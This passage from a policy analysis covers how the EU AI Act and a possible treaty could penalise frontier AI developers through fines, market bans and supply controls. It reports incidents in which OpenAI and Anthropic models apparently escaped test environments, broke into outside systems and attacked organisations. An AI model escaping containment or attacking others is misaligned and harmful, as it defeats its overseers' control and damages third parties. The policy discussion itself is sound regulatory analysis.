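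The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly a danger of large-scale harm, including from loss of control, cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold and the figure Anthropic now recommends. The Commission can also designate smaller models, and a developer can argue that a model above the threshold should not count.

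The Act does not cap training compute or abilities, so a developer that manages the risks properly may build as powerful a model as it likes. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. The code's central promise, quoted in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), is that developers will proceed with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The Commission may disagree with a developer's judgment, which could lead to the same kind of dispute over safeguards as a model-based treaty. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Meta has not, but the Act still binds it.

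### From questions to a sales ban

The Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of increasing severity: to demand documents, to evaluate a model, and to require the developer to change or withdraw it.

Evaluators can get far more access than outside testers usually have. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets them ask for a model's weights and source code, and for all the access the developer's own employees have. They can also make the developer switch off any logging of their tests, which would make it harder for the company to learn the questions and train its model to fail them.

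After an evaluation, the European Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious risk. Article 93 of the AI Act also lets it ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that ignores a request can be fined. The developer can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the matter.

In an urgent case, the Commission can order a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs only preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. If an American developer broke a limit in a twelve-day training run, such an order could prevent a European release but could not stop the training.

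Fines take longer. The Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, the Commission opened its first case against X in December 2023 and imposed a fine two years later. The AI Office is also small. Soares reports that in July 2026 it had 145 staff, including 38 on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance.

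### The largest possible fine for Anthropic

Article 101 of the AI Act sets the maximum fine at 3 per cent of a developer's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to developers with turnover below €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

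Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. For a full year at that rate, the maximum would be

4 × $17 billion × 3% = $2.04 billion

This is only an estimate. A decision in 2027 would use the company's actual revenue for 2026, which includes earlier quarters with lower sales.

A fine of $2 billion would hurt a company that made an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter. But Anthropic also spent $5 billion on short-term compute that quarter and has $895.4 billion of compute commitments (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A developer that spends this much to stay ahead might accept the fine as a business cost. Exclusion from the EU market would be a stronger threat. If the EU provided a fifth of Anthropic's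 revenue, for example, the company would lose $13.6 billion in sales a year.

### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

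Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. The requests covered outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and whether they run the models in environments the models cannot break out of. On the same day, the Act's scientific panel held a special meeting on incidents of lost control, according to the European Commission.

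Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. The Commission also wanted to know whether the attacks had affected any organisation in the EU. A Commission spokesperson said it had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, then, neither company faced formal proceedings.

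### Whether the Act covers testing

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not apply to these incidents, because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Article 2(6) also excludes models that a developer builds and uses only for scientific research and development.

The second exclusion probably does not help either company much. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reads it narrowly because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at a product. He borrows a test from EU chemicals law, which treats research as scientific if it is done on a small scale under controlled conditions. Training a model to study how deception arises might qualify, but improving a commercial model would not. He concedes that the scale test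 is debatable, since some purely scientific projects, such as the Large Hadron Collider, are enormous.

Article 2(8) is the stronger defence. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code of Practice supports this reading, because it requires developers to assess systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code, but it is voluntary and cannot override an exclusion in the Act.

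Much may depend on whether the models were already on sale. If they were, the wording of Article 2(8) does not cover the tests, because they did not come before release. If the models were not yet on sale, the companies have a good argument, and the Commission may prefer to settle for binding commitments on safer testing. The Commission could also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to its questions, which would be easier to prove than poor risk assessment.

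### How a developer could avoid the penalty

A developer that dislikes the rules can stop selling in the EU. The Commission could still fine it for earlier breaches, normally within five years. Collecting the money would be hard if the developer had no European assets, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines.

Some companies have changed their products to satisfy European regulators, and others have withheld them from the EU. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country, then restored it four weeks later after adding privacy notices and age checks. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a new image-processing model in the EU because of uncertainty about regulation.

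Developers that stay in the EU market may apply EU rules everywhere, because training one model is cheaper than training two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this wider pattern the Brussels effect. The effect would be weaker if a developer could sell Europeans an older model and keep the newest for other markets.

The Act is harder to apply to a model that the developer never sells. Pistillo considers it an open question whether the Act covers such models, but gives several reasons why it might. The Act applies when a company supplies an AI system "for own use in the Union", which could include use by staff in a European office. It also applies when people in the EU use the system's output. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that an exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that kept the model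 and its output inside the United States would still have a strong defence. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military or national security purposes.

The home state may also retaliate. Soares reports that after the Commission announced in July 2026 that it was fining Google €890 million under another digital law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". In December 2025 the United States had already barred Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner, from entering the country over his role in regulating online platforms. The Commission does not need American consent to enforce the Act, but EU governments may hesitate if enforcement puts their exports or military protection at risk.

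### A penalty common to all members

A treaty could make retaliation harder by having all its members impose the same penalty. Each would pass a law allowing a developer to sell AI services in its territory only while the developer complies with the treaty. An adverse report from the treaty's inspectors would trigger a sales ban in every member state unless the members voted to stop it, as in the snapback clause suggested earlier. The developer's home state could not stop the penalty by threatening one government, and no member could gain business by keeping its market open to the developer.

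The ban would have to cover all of the developer's products, including those it sold through other companies. Otherwise a developer could break the limit with an internal model and keep selling its older ones. Such a ban would go further than the AI Act, which lets the Commission restrict the model in question. Members would not usually need to justify the ban as a countermeasure, since states may generally refuse unsafe products if they apply the same rule to domestic and foreign sellers.

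Fines would need more coordination. The EU calculates its maximum fine from worldwide turnover, so ten members that copied the rule could together fine a company 30 per cent of its annual turnover for one breach. The treaty could set a single fine and divide the money among members, or let each member base its fine on sales in its own territory.

### How much of the market the members would need

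The earlier formula for compliance, g ≤ p × c, gives a rough answer for a developer that cares only about money. For a market ban, the cost c is the profit the developer would lose, so the members' share of its revenue, s, must satisfy

s ≥ g ÷ (p × m × R × T)

where g is still the gain from a breach and p the probability of a response, R is the developer's yearly revenue, m is the fraction of revenue left after the cost of serving customers, and T is the length of the ban in years. Suppose that R is $68 billion, as in the estimate for Anthropic, that half of it is left after costs, and that the ban lasts two years and has an 80 per cent chance of taking effect. The bottom of the fraction is then $54.4 billion.

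| Gain from the breach | Share of revenue the members need |
|---|---|
| $5 billion | 9% |
| $20 billion | 37% |
| $40 billion | 74% |
| $60 billion | More than 100%, so no market ban would be enough |

The EU, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia produce roughly 30 per cent of world economic output. If a developer made the same share of its sales there, a joint ban by these countries would deter breaches worth up to about $16 billion. The figure for an American developer is probably lower, because it is likely to earn more of its revenue at home. Like a refusal to sell chips, a ban could therefore deter an ordinary commercial breach but not a bid for a decisive lead.

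The home state could also compensate the company. On the same assumptions, a two-year ban by these countries would cost the developer about $20 billion in profit. The American government spends close to $1 trillion a year on defence and could cover that loss if it wanted the model badly enough. A market ban is more promising when a company acts against its government's wishes, or when the government does not care enough to pay.

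Restricting a developer's supplies requires control of a much larger share of the market than restricting its sales, because the developer needs only part of the world's supply. If it needs a tenth of all advanced chips and can outbid other buyers, the members must control more than nine tenths of them. Very few goods are that concentrated, but ASML's chip-printing machines are, and ASML is based in the Netherlands, an EU member. The EU therefore has a second means of pressure that the AI Act does not use. It would work more slowly than a market ban, which would start to reduce a developer's income immediately.
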